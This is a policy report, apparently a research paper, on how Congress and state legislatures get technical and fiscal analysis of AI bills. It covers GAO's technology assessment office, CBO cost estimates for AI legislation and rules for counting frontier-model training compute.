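The Congressional Research Service (CRS) usually starts from a legal text. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), for example, describes selected provisions of the act and raises possible issues for Congress. The act has a title on cyberspace with a subtitle on AI, and other relevant provisions appear elsewhere in the law. CRS published the brief in April 2026, less than four months after the president signed the act.

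Answering the Illinois member's question about preemption would require the same sort of reading, and CRS could start as soon as Trahan published her new text.

*Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress*, one of the broad guides from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes federal responsibility for science policy as "highly decentralized", with many House and Senate committees each in charge of a part. The June AI draft would have gone to as many as eight committees. An aide on one of them may not know that STAA has already advised another committee on a similar clause, or that CRS has a specialist on the subject. Funding more analysts would not solve this problem by itself.

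### The two drafts from the biotechnology commission

The National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 review looked at six kinds of technical support for Congress and found gaps in four. The academy recommended that Congress strengthen CRS and STAA and add a small adviser's office to help committees hire experts. GAO has since enlarged STAA, but Congress never created the adviser's office. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, included both ideas in draft bills it released in July 2026.

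| | Tech FUTURES Act | Tech CONNECT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Writes STAA into law as an office within GAO | Creates an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor |
| Who chooses the head | The Comptroller General, after consulting committees | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore, from three CRS and three STAA staff whom two committees recommend |
| Work | Studies, memoranda, briefings and scanning for trends, for any member or committee | Assessments for any member or committee, monthly briefings, help for committees hiring experts |
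| Money | Authorises $13.4 million a year | Names no sum |
| Term | Congress reconsiders the office after ten years | The adviser serves five years, renewable |

STAA is an internal GAO team, so a future Comptroller General could presumably shrink it or merge it with another. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make that harder by giving the team a separate line in GAO's budget request and promising its staff "complete research independence", words that Graves and Schuman had suggested borrowing from the statute that governs CRS. Under the act, the Comptroller General could hire AI specialists outside the civil service rules and bring in fellows for up to two years. At the start of each Congress, STAA would also have to tell every member which subjects it could analyse for them.

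The draft's $13.4 million is a smaller sum than it looks. GAO estimated in 2019 that staff for STAA would cost $15 million in the following fiscal year, when the team had about 70 people. At that rate, $13.4 million would pay for about 63 people, little more than a third of the 175 projected for 2025. The sum makes sense as an addition to STAA's existing funding, and the fact sheet from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology does mention building on existing work. But the draft authorises the money for carrying out the whole section, which covers everything the office does, so appropriators could read it as a full budget. The authorisation would also only permit spending, although the fact sheet incorrectly states that the bill "would appropriate" the money.

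The draft bill's fullest instruction to weigh a technology's benefits and risks applies only to assessments and recommendations that the president or an agency has sent to Congress. A broader clause lets the office prepare studies on members' own legislative priorities, so this gap may not matter in practice. But a bill meant to secure technology assessment should explicitly assign that work to the office.

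The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would make the adviser more of a broker than a researcher. If the adviser came from CRS, the deputy would have to come from STAA, and vice versa. The office could lend its staff to committees and keep a database of science fellows looking for placements. For an AI bill that eight committees share, this staffing help could be more useful than another report, because a committee with its own engineer can make better use of the reports it already gets.

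Two of its provisions need more thought. The monthly briefings would include "contributions from leaders in technology industries", who already have many opportunities to brief Congress, but the draft does not require contributions from their critics. Either chamber could also remove the adviser by its own resolution, so a party with a bare majority in the House could dismiss someone whose advice it disliked.

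No member had introduced either draft when the commission released them.

### Can auditors look ahead?

The main objection to giving this work to GAO, raised almost as soon as the work began, is that GAO has the culture of an audit organisation. Outside reviewers of the 2002 biometrics study thought GAO had done "a very good job", but warned that this culture is "quite different" from what technology assessment requires. Takano and Casten make the same point in a line quoted by Behrens: "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates." An auditor compares what an agency did with what it was supposed to do, and relies on records to prove it. No such records exist for a model that no one has trained yet, so studying one requires judgements that can't be fully documented.

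Kevin Kosar takes a similar view, calling STAA "better than nothing." Another concern is whether the host agency wants the added role. In 1995 an attempt to save OTA's functions by moving them to CRS nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it, and the move might have cut into the library's budget. GAO's recent leaders have been much more willing. Gene Dodaro, then its head, told Congress in 2019 that GAO was ready to take on OTA's responsibilities, but his successors may have other priorities.

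GAO replies that it has "substantially closed" the gaps found in 2019. It cites the consultations and Spotlights, shorter assessments on subjects such as generative AI, and a new series of papers on technologies that may matter later. The series is the most direct response to the criticism about anticipation. Its two issues up to April 2026 cover gene editing, manufacturing in space, biodegradable plastics, neural implants, general-purpose robots and ways to deal with orbital debris. GAO can therefore write about future technologies, although it has not yet used the series for frontier AI models.

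The reply is convincing on quick help but weaker on foresight, where GAO is assessing its own work and mostly counts what it has produced. The projection of 175 staff also predates a squeeze on the whole agency. Even if Congress granted the 5.9 per cent increase Williams Brown requested for 2027, GAO would have 10 per cent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

Graves and Schuman prefer a hybrid. GAO's STAA would keep most of OTA's old mission but concentrate on federal programmes and spending, where an auditor's skills and access help. A new, smaller Technology Assessment Service would study emerging technologies and advise on regulating private companies. Graves and Schuman think GAO may be too inflexible for questions that involve values as well as facts, such as the ethics of gene editing. If it was unclear which office should take a request, the two directors would decide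 with the requester.

For frontier AI, this division would send most of the work to the new service. GAO would naturally write the FRONTIER Act's yearly report on licensed verifiers, as the bill provides. But Congress has to decide where to set a compute threshold and what an audit should measure before there is a federal programme to audit, and those are questions about regulating private companies. On this subject, the hybrid is therefore closer to creating a new office than to strengthening the existing ones.

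The paper dates from January 2020, when STAA was a year old, and it repeats a warning about audit culture that was made about GAO's first assessment. STAA has since written dozens more assessments. Before paying for a second office, a committee could test the objection at little cost by asking STAA for a study of compute thresholds with options specific enough to draft legislation from.

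## The case for an estimate on every AI bill

GAO would study compute thresholds only if somebody asked, and the study would matter only if members read it. A cost estimate avoids both problems because CBO has to write one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and it puts the main figures in a box at the top of the first page. Some people therefore want a similar estimate for every AI bill, perhaps with computing power listed beside the dollars.

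Their argument starts from legislators' lack of time. For *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert (2023) interviewed 24 people in and around the California legislature about how it uses health research. One described hearings with 25 to 30 bills at a time. Others said that staff in a hurry turn to lobbyists, who answer faster than academics. An aide in that position won't open a long assessment, however good it is, but she may well read two pages that come with the bill in a familiar format.

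The format is familiar in Washington. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the office publishes about a thousand estimates a year, and CBO (2026) counted 166 in the last quarter of 2025. Members of Congress also ask for them. In CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), Representative Buddy Carter asks the director to commit to prioritising a score for a bill on cancer therapies.

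Scores also play a role in procedure, unlike GAO assessments. A member can object on the floor if a committee brings up a bill without publishing CBO's statement on its mandates, or if the bill breaks certain budget rules. That gives sponsors a reason to care about the estimate, and sometimes to rewrite the bill. How much of this would carry over to AI depends on what CBO counts and which figures the rules apply to.

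### How CBO makes a score

CBO's analysts compare a bill as written with current law, ignoring its sponsors' intentions and any amendments that might follow. For programmes that continue automatically, such as Social Security, they use CBO's ten-year baseline. For programmes that Congress funds each year, the starting point in future years is usually zero, because Congress has not yet provided the money. A bill that merely extends such a programme at its present budget therefore appears as a new cost, as CBO explains in its answers to common questions.

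The analysts then work out what the bill would make agencies do. For a regulatory bill, they mostly estimate how many staff the work would need. A new duty counts as a cost even when the bill provides no money for it, because the agency would have to take people off other work. But a duty that the agency would carry out anyway adds little or nothing to the estimate. If a bill required CAISI to keep evaluating AI models as it does now, CBO would probably score that provision at close to zero, even though the provision could prevent a future Commerce Secretary from ending the work.

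CBO also separates direct spending, which needs no further vote, from spending that needs a later appropriation. Fines and taxes usually count as revenue. Estimates cover ten years for direct spending and revenue, and usually five for spending that needs an appropriation. A bill that changes direct spending can face a point of order, a member's objection that the bill violates a rule. It also comes under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, which can lead to automatic spending cuts if new laws add to the deficit on balance. Neither applies to a bill that only gives an agency new work and leaves the funding to later appropriations.

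Most AI regulation would give agencies that sort of work. Opponents could quote a large estimate in debate, but the estimate alone would not let them block the bill.

CBO's conventional estimates account for how people would respond to a law but assume that the size of the economy stays the same. An estimate for an AI bill could include a drop in fines because developers broke a rule less often, but not slower economic growth because they released fewer models. Including growth requires what CBO calls dynamic analysis, which Congress can order for particular bills. In either case, CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Its figures are advisory, since the Budget Committees enforce the budget rules and can use other numbers.

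### The private-sector mandate test

CBO assesses the cost to AI companies under a separate test, set by the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. It counts anything a bill would require or prohibit as a mandate, except duties that come with joining a voluntary programme. It adds up what companies would spend to comply and any income they would lose because of a ban, assuming they comply as efficiently as possible. It then checks whether the total would exceed a threshold in any of the first five years. The threshold was $100 million in 1996 and, adjusted for inflation, is $214 million in 2026.

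CBO's total leaves out effects on jobs, prices and economic growth, as well as whatever companies already spend to obey existing laws. California and New York already require safety plans from frontier AI developers, so a developer that reused its California plan to meet a federal requirement would add almost nothing to the total. The estimate for a federal law therefore falls as states require more, even though the developer's total spending is the same.

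Exceeding the threshold has little effect on a bill that regulates private companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021), members can raise a cost-based point of order only against unfunded mandates on state, local and tribal governments. For mandates on private companies, the act requires only that Congress have the cost information. Under the act, a bill that cost AI developers $2 billion a year would face no more procedural difficulty than one that cost them $2 million.

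In 1999 a House committee approved the Mandates Information Act, which would have extended the point of order to private-sector mandates. The committee complained in its report that Congress often lacked adequate information about what such mandates cost and focused "only on the benefits". The House passed broadly similar bills in four successive Congresses starting in 2011, but none had become law by 2021, according to CRS.

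Few bills reach the threshold. Of the 428 bills CBO reviewed in 2012, 80 contained private-sector mandates and 14 had mandates that would exceed the threshold, according to Bond Case Briefs' *A Review of CBO's Activities in 2012* (2013).

### The estimate for the model theft bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April 2026, and CBO published its estimate 36 days later. The bill would have federal agencies identify foreign organisations that illicitly access the technical characteristics of American AI models in order to copy them or improve their own. The Commerce Department would share information about these threats with the models' owners, and the foreign organisations would face export controls and sanctions.

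CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is three pages long. CBO concluded from similar federal programmes for sharing threat information that agencies would need the equivalent of five more full-time employees. Staff and operating expenses would total $7 million a year from 2027, or $35 million over 2026–2031. That is $1.4 million a year for each employee, so most of the money is presumably for the online platforms that would collect and distribute the information, though CBO doesn't give a breakdown.

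CBO expected the bill to barely change direct spending and revenue, with a net reduction in deficits of less than $500,000 over ten years. It expected the government to deny more export licences, and a few more people to pay penalties for breaking export laws. Agencies can spend part of those penalties without an appropriation. Pay-as-you-go procedures apply to these small changes in direct spending and revenue, but not to the $35 million, by far the largest figure in the estimate.

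The bill also contains a private-sector mandate, whose cost would fall mainly on people and companies that might deal with the thieves. Banks, for instance, might have to watch for transactions with newly sanctioned organisations and block those organisations' assets, and some American companies would lose foreign customers. CBO expected few to be affected and put the cost "well below" $214 million.

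The estimate doesn't cover how many thefts the bill would prevent or what the stolen models would be worth, because CBO's instructions are to estimate budgetary effects and mandate costs. A member could learn from it that the bill would cost little, but not whether it would work. A nervous sponsor might welcome the omission, because a small cost is easier to defend than a disputed forecast of how foreign laboratories would respond.

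### CBO's other AI estimates

CBO usually treats AI bills as small staffing changes. CBO (2024) expected H.R. 9466, a bill on voluntary guidelines for AI systems, to require one more employee at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CBO's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimates that the same agency would need three more employees. LegiStorm's *AI Accountability Act* (2024) reproduces CBO's $3 million estimate for a bill requiring a study of ways to hold AI systems accountable.

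The larger estimates are for bills whose text specifies the staff or the funding. Under H.R. 7003, the Commerce bureau that handles export licences could hire up to 25 technical experts. CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) estimates that each would cost about $390,000 a year, including operating expenses, and that the whole bill would cost $45 million over 2026–2031. H.R. 5351 would authorise about $1.1 billion a year for AI education, and CBO estimated that agencies would spend $2.8 billion by 2031. It is by far the most expensive of these bills because of the sum its sponsors wrote into it.

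Estimating gets harder when a bill would make AI companies do something.

| Bill | What it asks of private parties | Federal spending that needs appropriation | Private-sector mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9466 (2024) | Help develop voluntary guidelines | $1 million over 2025–2029 | None |
| H.R. 9720 (2024) | Help design voluntary incident reporting | $3 million over 2025–2029 | None |
| H.R. 8283 (2026) | Avoid and report dealings with sanctioned organisations | $35 million over 2026–2031 | Well below the threshold |
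| S. 3312 (2024) | Certify compliance with new testing standards (for "critical-impact" AI organisations) | Not estimated | CBO could not determine the cost |

S. 3312 is the closest of the four to a frontier AI law. CBO (2024) could not determine whether the bill's certification duty would exceed the threshold, then $200 million, because nobody had released the standards that companies would have to meet. This difficulty is common, and CBO (2025) lists six sources of uncertainty in its cost estimates, including broad legislative language, missing data and dependence on a future event. A bill creating a new AI regulator with power to write its own rules could easily involve all three.

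A large cost can also fall outside the definition of a mandate. H.R. 3447, a chip-security bill, would attach new security conditions to export licences for advanced AI chips. CBO (2026) did not treat these conditions as mandates, because exporters cannot presume that the government will approve a licence. The only mandate it counted was a requirement for companies that don't need a licence to provide information when asked, and it estimated that cost to be below the threshold. If the security features were expensive to build, the mandate total would not include that expense.

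CBO appears to have published no estimate for the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists as pending in committee. It also seems to have published none for H.R. 9363, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, although the House Science Committee had a substitute text for the bill in June 2026. The bill would set up a federal centre to evaluate frontier models, and PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, describes the evaluations as voluntary. CBO would probably count the cost of the centre's staff and find no mandate.

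The FRONTIER Act would be much harder to estimate. CBO could estimate the cost of the new Under Secretary's staff as it did for H.R. 7003, where 25 experts cost about $10 million a year. For the mandate, it would need to know how many companies the bill covers and what verification will cost. If the bill covered ten companies, they would have to spend an average of more than $21.4 million each in a single year to exceed the threshold. Audits and reports alone might not cost that much. But CBO also counts lost income, and the government could suspend work on a model or its use for 45 days at a time. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $600 million over 45 days, so one suspension of its main model might exceed the threshold. CBO would have to judge how likely a suspension was before the office that would order it existed.

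CBO might reasonably decline to give a figure, as it did for S. 3312. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mandates Information Act*, under the bill of that name a private-sector mandate whose cost CBO couldn't determine would have faced the same point of order as a bill with no estimate. To avoid that, sponsors would have had good reason to put detailed standards in their bills. That might be an improvement for most industries, but in frontier AI it would push Congress to write technical details into statute that a regulator may need to change within a year.

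### California's estimate for an AI safety commission

California's LAO has had to produce an estimate for a more ambitious scheme, a proposed ballot initiative that would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. The commission would have registered frontier AI companies, reviewed their plans for preventing harm, and had limited power to delay increases in their systems' capabilities. It could have fined a company up to 20 per cent of its California revenue, and some wilful violations would have been felonies punishable by two to six years in prison.

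The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Director of Finance sent their fiscal analysis to the attorney general in a four-page letter on 20 January. They expected the commission to cost "tens of millions of dollars annually", for staff with AI expertise, investigations, audits and legal work. Registration fees, yearly assessments and penalties would generally cover the cost. The assessments could reach 0.5 per cent of a company's California revenue. At that rate, raising $30 million from assessments would require the regulated companies to have a combined $6 billion in California revenue. If the first fees didn't cover the cost of setting up the commission, the state could lend it up to $10 million.

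The LAO acknowledged uncertainties that a single figure would not show. It did not know how many companies the measure would cover, how the commission would use its powers, how companies would react or how much of the measure would survive in court. It also said that AI companies might change their research or investment in California, which would affect profits and jobs there and therefore tax revenue. CBO's conventional method would exclude this possibility. The LAO called the effect uncertain and gave no figure. The summary at the end of its letter mentions only the regulatory costs and the fees, not the possible change in tax revenue.

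The letter lists the harms that companies' plans would have to address, including loss of jobs, safety risks and loss of human control. It contains no estimate of how much harm the commission would prevent, so the fiscal analysis is hard to use as a guide to voting. Tens of millions of dollars a year would be well worth spending if the commission prevented a serious attack, but not if it mostly reviewed paperwork. California prepares these letters before an initiative's backers can collect signatures, so a measure can have a letter without ever reaching the ballot.

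### A fuller estimate from California's health insurance bills

California's legislature already gets a fuller kind of estimate for health insurance mandates, such as a requirement that insurers pay for a particular treatment. When a member proposes one, the California Health Benefits Review Program reviews the evidence on whether the treatment works and estimates what the mandate would cost and how it would affect people's health, all in one report.

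The programme is affiliated with universities, which lets it use specialists from several fields. The people Ashtari and colleagues interviewed thought several features made it trustworthy. Its funding doesn't depend on the legislature or the governor, and no party appoints its staff. It has rules on conflicts of interest, publishes its methods, sends its work to peer reviewers and makes no recommendations. One interviewee said that legislators are sometimes disappointed by a finding but accept it as neutral, so they are "arguing on an accepted baseline."

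That is what advocates of AI estimates hope for, but the evidence is limited. The study included only three legislators, and its six research staff came from a group of offices that included the programme itself. Still, the interviewees did not praise every office that calls itself nonpartisan, and one said colleagues expected the LAO's work to lean left. If that view is common, having the LAO write a fuller AI estimate might not produce a baseline that both parties accept.

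The health programme's subject also makes its work easier. Insurance bills resemble one another, so analysts can reuse their methods, and they can often draw on clinical trials and records of what insurers have paid. AI bills range from scholarships to export sanctions, and there are no trials showing how often an outside audit stops a dangerous release. Limiting the fuller estimate to bills that put duties on frontier developers would be more practical. Even then, analysts might often have to report in the section on effectiveness that a bill's effects are unknown.

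Analysts could still tell members how much harm a bill would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose a frontier law cost companies $214 million a year, and the only disaster it could prevent would cause $1 billion in property damage, the amount in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The law would have to cut the chance of that disaster by about 21 percentage points a year to pay for itself. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of about 0.2 points would be enough. This calculation leaves out deaths, which would matter more than property damage in many of the cases people fear. But members could ask witnesses whether the law would reduce the risk by that much, and CBO would not have to predict the disaster.

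### Two estimates of what AI laws cost

Without official figures, legislators rely on think tanks and trade groups. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, estimated the cost of complying with two California privacy rules. One required businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data, and the other gave consumers rights over automated decisions, such as those on loans or jobs.

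For risk assessments, Rinehart started with the state's figures. The state's economists estimated that each business would need 120 hours in the first year at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They did not know how many businesses the rule would cover, so they averaged three scenarios and got a first-year cost of about $207 million. Later years would cost $31 million to $62 million each. Rinehart objected to the averaging and thought the estimate should assume that all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to comply. He also noted that small companies might have to hire consultants at much higher rates.

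Those criticisms are fair, but Rinehart's ten-year totals are wrong. One year at $207 million and nine at $31 million to $62 million add up to about $490 million to $770 million, even before discounting, but he gives $4 billion to $7 billion. His total for automated decisions, $18 billion to $28 billion, is also about nine times the sum of the state's yearly figures. Both totals almost exactly match the result of counting the whole ten-year cost once in each of the ten years, discounted at the 2 per cent rate he used. His preferred figures, which assume that every business complies, have the same problem.

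Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours for a first risk assessment, several times the official figure, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. He calls all the estimates "heroic" and treats the chatbots' answers as a rough check. The check is weak because a chatbot has never done the work and may repeat complaints about paperwork from its training data.

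His third example, the most relevant to frontier AI, is a proposed federal rule that would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on this, and trade groups said that was far too low. The highest estimate Rinehart quotes, from the head of a payments company, is $815,500 a year for each company. Even then, 15 companies would spend about $12 million, a small fraction of the mandate threshold. Reporting to a regulator is therefore unlikely to make a frontier law expensive. The larger costs would come from outside verification, or from delaying or withdrawing a model.

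The trade group CCIA's estimate for preemption is much broader, covering how much state AI laws would slow the whole economy's use of AI. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts $561 billion in extra tax revenue and $39 billion in savings from cheaper federal contracts.

CCIA gets the $39 billion by assuming that the government will spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years, that workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive, and that preemption will increase the use of AI by 20 per cent. Multiplying the last two gives a productivity gain of 3 per cent, which CCIA expects contractors to pass on in full through lower prices. The 15 per cent comes from CCIA's own research centre, and CCIA offers no evidence for the 20 per cent.

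The tax estimate has a more serious flaw, because it credits preemption with all of AI's effect on GDP. CCIA started with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. It then counted the usual federal share of that extra GDP, 17.3 per cent, as tax revenue from preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP for ten years with the state laws in place. CCIA itself argues only that the state laws would slow adoption and delay most of the benefits.

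Its calculation for contracts assumes that preemption raises AI use by only 20 per cent. If the extra tax revenue rose in the same proportion, preemption would bring in about $112 billion, or about $94 billion if Penn Wharton's forecast already assumed preemption. Either amount would still be large, but both depend on the unsupported 20 per cent assumption.

CCIA wants these gains "counted in fiscal impact scores." Under CBO's conventional method the $561 billion would not count, because all of it comes from a larger economy. Congress could order a dynamic analysis, but CBO would then have to estimate for itself how much the state laws slow the use of AI and examine which laws a particular bill would displace. CCIA counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025 alone, on many subjects, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would limit new state obligations in only three areas.

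## How compute and development cost are counted

Before CBO could estimate how many companies the FRONTIER Act covers, someone would have to decide which operations count towards its 10²⁶ threshold and which dollars count towards its spending tests. The arithmetic is fairly simple, and most of the disagreement is about what to include.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives:

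training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so an analyst should count only the active ones. The European Union AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), specified this count. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the formula only for dense models.

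The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in a week would take about 530,000 such chips at that speed.

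Here is an invented example. A company trains a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Sixty days is about 5.18 million seconds, so the total is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.18 million ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A dense model with 400 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would give the same answer by the first formula.

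Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods across 23 real estimates in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

Asking for both the hardware and model estimates is sensible because a wide gap between them can reveal a mistake or omission. Averaging them is harder to defend. If the hardware method gave 1.15 × 10²⁶ and the model method gave 8 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A regulator should find out why the estimates differ before choosing a value between them.

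### What a training run costs

The hypothetical run uses 28.8 million chip-hours. The same computation costs about $58 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and about $115 million at $4.

If the company owns its chips, the project's cost depends on the accounting. Suppose the chips cost $30,000 each, or $600 million in all. The project costs $600 million if the company counts the full purchase price, but about $25 million, before electricity, if it spreads that price over four years of use and counts only the 60 days. None of these figures includes salaries, data licences or earlier experiments.

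The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion test covers a company's AI development spending over three years, so one $58 million training run would be a small part of it. Chip purchases could add much more to the total. Unless the rules treat buying and renting chips alike, two companies that train identical models could end up in different tiers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a count of this kind in its December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours, which cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. People who quote the figure as the cost of developing V3 are therefore claiming more than DeepSeek did.

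The same report gives enough detail to check the computation. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while counting all of them gives about 6 × 10²⁵. Only the higher figure exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The chip-hours show that the lower figure is right. It implies about 330 trillion operations a second from each chip, which is plausible, while the higher figure implies a speed well beyond what the chips can reach.

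### The distillation loophole

Suppose the company in the invented example had first trained a larger model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, kept it for internal use, and then trained the 4.1 × 10²⁵ model on the larger model's outputs. This is distillation, with the larger model as teacher and the smaller one as student.

Neither model passes 10²⁶ by itself, but together they took about 1.2 × 10²⁶. A law with a 10²⁶ threshold would not cover the company if it counted only each model's own training, but would if it added the teacher's training to the student's. The student may have acquired much of its ability from the teacher, so the first rule lets a developer leave two-thirds of the computation out of the count while keeping most of its benefit.

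A teacher model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be easier to catch, because it alone would bring its developer under the FRONTIER Act. Somebody else's teacher is harder to catch, because a company that trains on the outputs of a rival's model probably doesn't know how much computation went into that model.

### Seven principles for a counting rule

In 2025 three AI researchers proposed seven principles for writing these rules, partly to close gaps like this one.

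Erben and colleagues start by counting all the computation and spending that went into a model, including teacher models and the making of training data. Generating data can take far more computation than training on it. They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on it took about 10¹¹. A count limited to the training step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the total.

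Another principle excludes open resources, such as public datasets and downloadable models. Everyone has access to these, so counting them would do little to distinguish developers. It would also be unfair to a two-person company that adapted a free model, because the company's total would include all the computation used to build that model.

This exclusion can reopen the loophole. If the hypothetical company published its teacher model, the student's count would fall from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 4.1 × 10²⁵, though the student would be unchanged. One remedy would be to deny the exclusion to whoever released the resource.

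DeepSeek's R1 model, which followed V3, is a case where these two principles diverge. According to its paper on R1, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to train smaller models based on free ones from Alibaba and Meta. Because R1 is also free to download, another developer that did the same today could leave R1 and the base models out of its count and include only the last, short stage of training.

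The two papers also show how a full count could include the same work twice. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base version and used outputs from an R1-series model to improve the finished V3. If that R1-series model was also built on V3's base, adding its full total to V3's would count the base's training run twice. Upstream counting therefore needs a rule to count each run only once.

The researchers would also leave work done only to reduce risk out of the count. Otherwise a developer close to a threshold could avoid regulation by cutting its safety training. A lot of safety work would still count, because training a model on human ratings of its answers usually makes it both more useful and more cautious. Developers would have an incentive to label such work as purely safety, so a regulator would need a way to check.

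The principles allow estimates because exact figures often don't exist. A company that buys synthetic data (training data generated by a model) may not know how many samples the seller discarded. The European Commission also expects developers to make a first estimate before the main training run, based on their plan for it. If the estimate passes the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining their method.

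Reports should have separate entries for the main run, data generation, teacher models and later training. In the invented example, a single total of 4.1 × 10²⁵ would not show that a teacher model existed. Itemised figures would also let a legislature's analysts recalculate the totals when a bill's definition changed, without asking the companies to redo their reports.

Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, as they do in the FRONTIER Act, because cost doesn't always rise and fall with compute. A company might spend heavily on expert-written training data and use little computation, and the same computation becomes cheaper when the price of renting chips falls.

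The last principle is to update the rules regularly. The EU's experience suggests that this is easier for guidance than for law. Between its April 2025 draft guidance and the final version in July, the Commission raised its cutoff for calling a model "general-purpose" from 10²² operations to 10²³, after deciding that several of its small examples were research models outside the law's intended scope. The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk is in the AI Act itself. The Commission can change it, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to doing so (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

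Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years.

The researchers acknowledge that their principles would burden developers and create a risk to information security. Counting everything upstream means keeping records across teams, suppliers and several years of work. An itemised report would show how a company divides its effort between data, training and refinement, which would interest a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. A regulator that asked for these reports would have to protect them well.

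Erben and colleagues suggest that developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together take less than 20 per cent of training compute, which could make the burden smaller than it sounds. In the invented example, the company would not have to itemise many small steps, but it would still have to count the teacher, which is far too large to omit.

### The industry's rules and the EU's

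The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out how the forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, would count training compute. The forum and the European Commission both count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, and both ignore calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory. They differ from the seven principles, and from each other, on most of what a developer could use to lower its total.

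| | Industry brief | Final EU guidelines | Seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher for distillation | No rule | Leave out | Count, unless the teacher is openly available |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Count if the data is not public, including rejected samples | Count, unless the data is openly available |
| Discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out failed experiments | Count, if "everything upstream" is taken literally |
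| Later modification | Report only the best variant of each base model in a set period, such as six months | Add the developer's own later training to the total; another company takes on duties if its changes use more than a third of the original compute | Count the original and the changes, unless the original is openly available |
| Accuracy | Approximations may change the total by less than 5% | Estimate within 30% | Estimates allowed |

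Under the Commission's rule on synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. But generating data usually takes much less computation than training the model that generates it. Suppose the invented teacher has 600 billion parameters and produces a trillion tokens for the student. At two operations per parameter per token, that adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the student's total to about 4.3 × 10²⁵. This total does not include the 8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the teacher.

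In the EU this makes no difference to the invented company, because both models are already well above 10²⁵. If Congress copied the EU's counting rule but kept its own threshold of 10²⁶, the law would cover neither model.

The Commission requires a developer that merges existing models, or starts from another model's weights, to count the compute used to train those models, but exempts a developer that transfers the same abilities through distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The exemption applies even when the teacher is the developer's own model and the developer has its compute records. There is a practical reason for leniency when the teacher belongs to another company and its training compute is secret. Limiting the exemption to teachers whose training compute the developer cannot reasonably estimate would remove much of the loophole.

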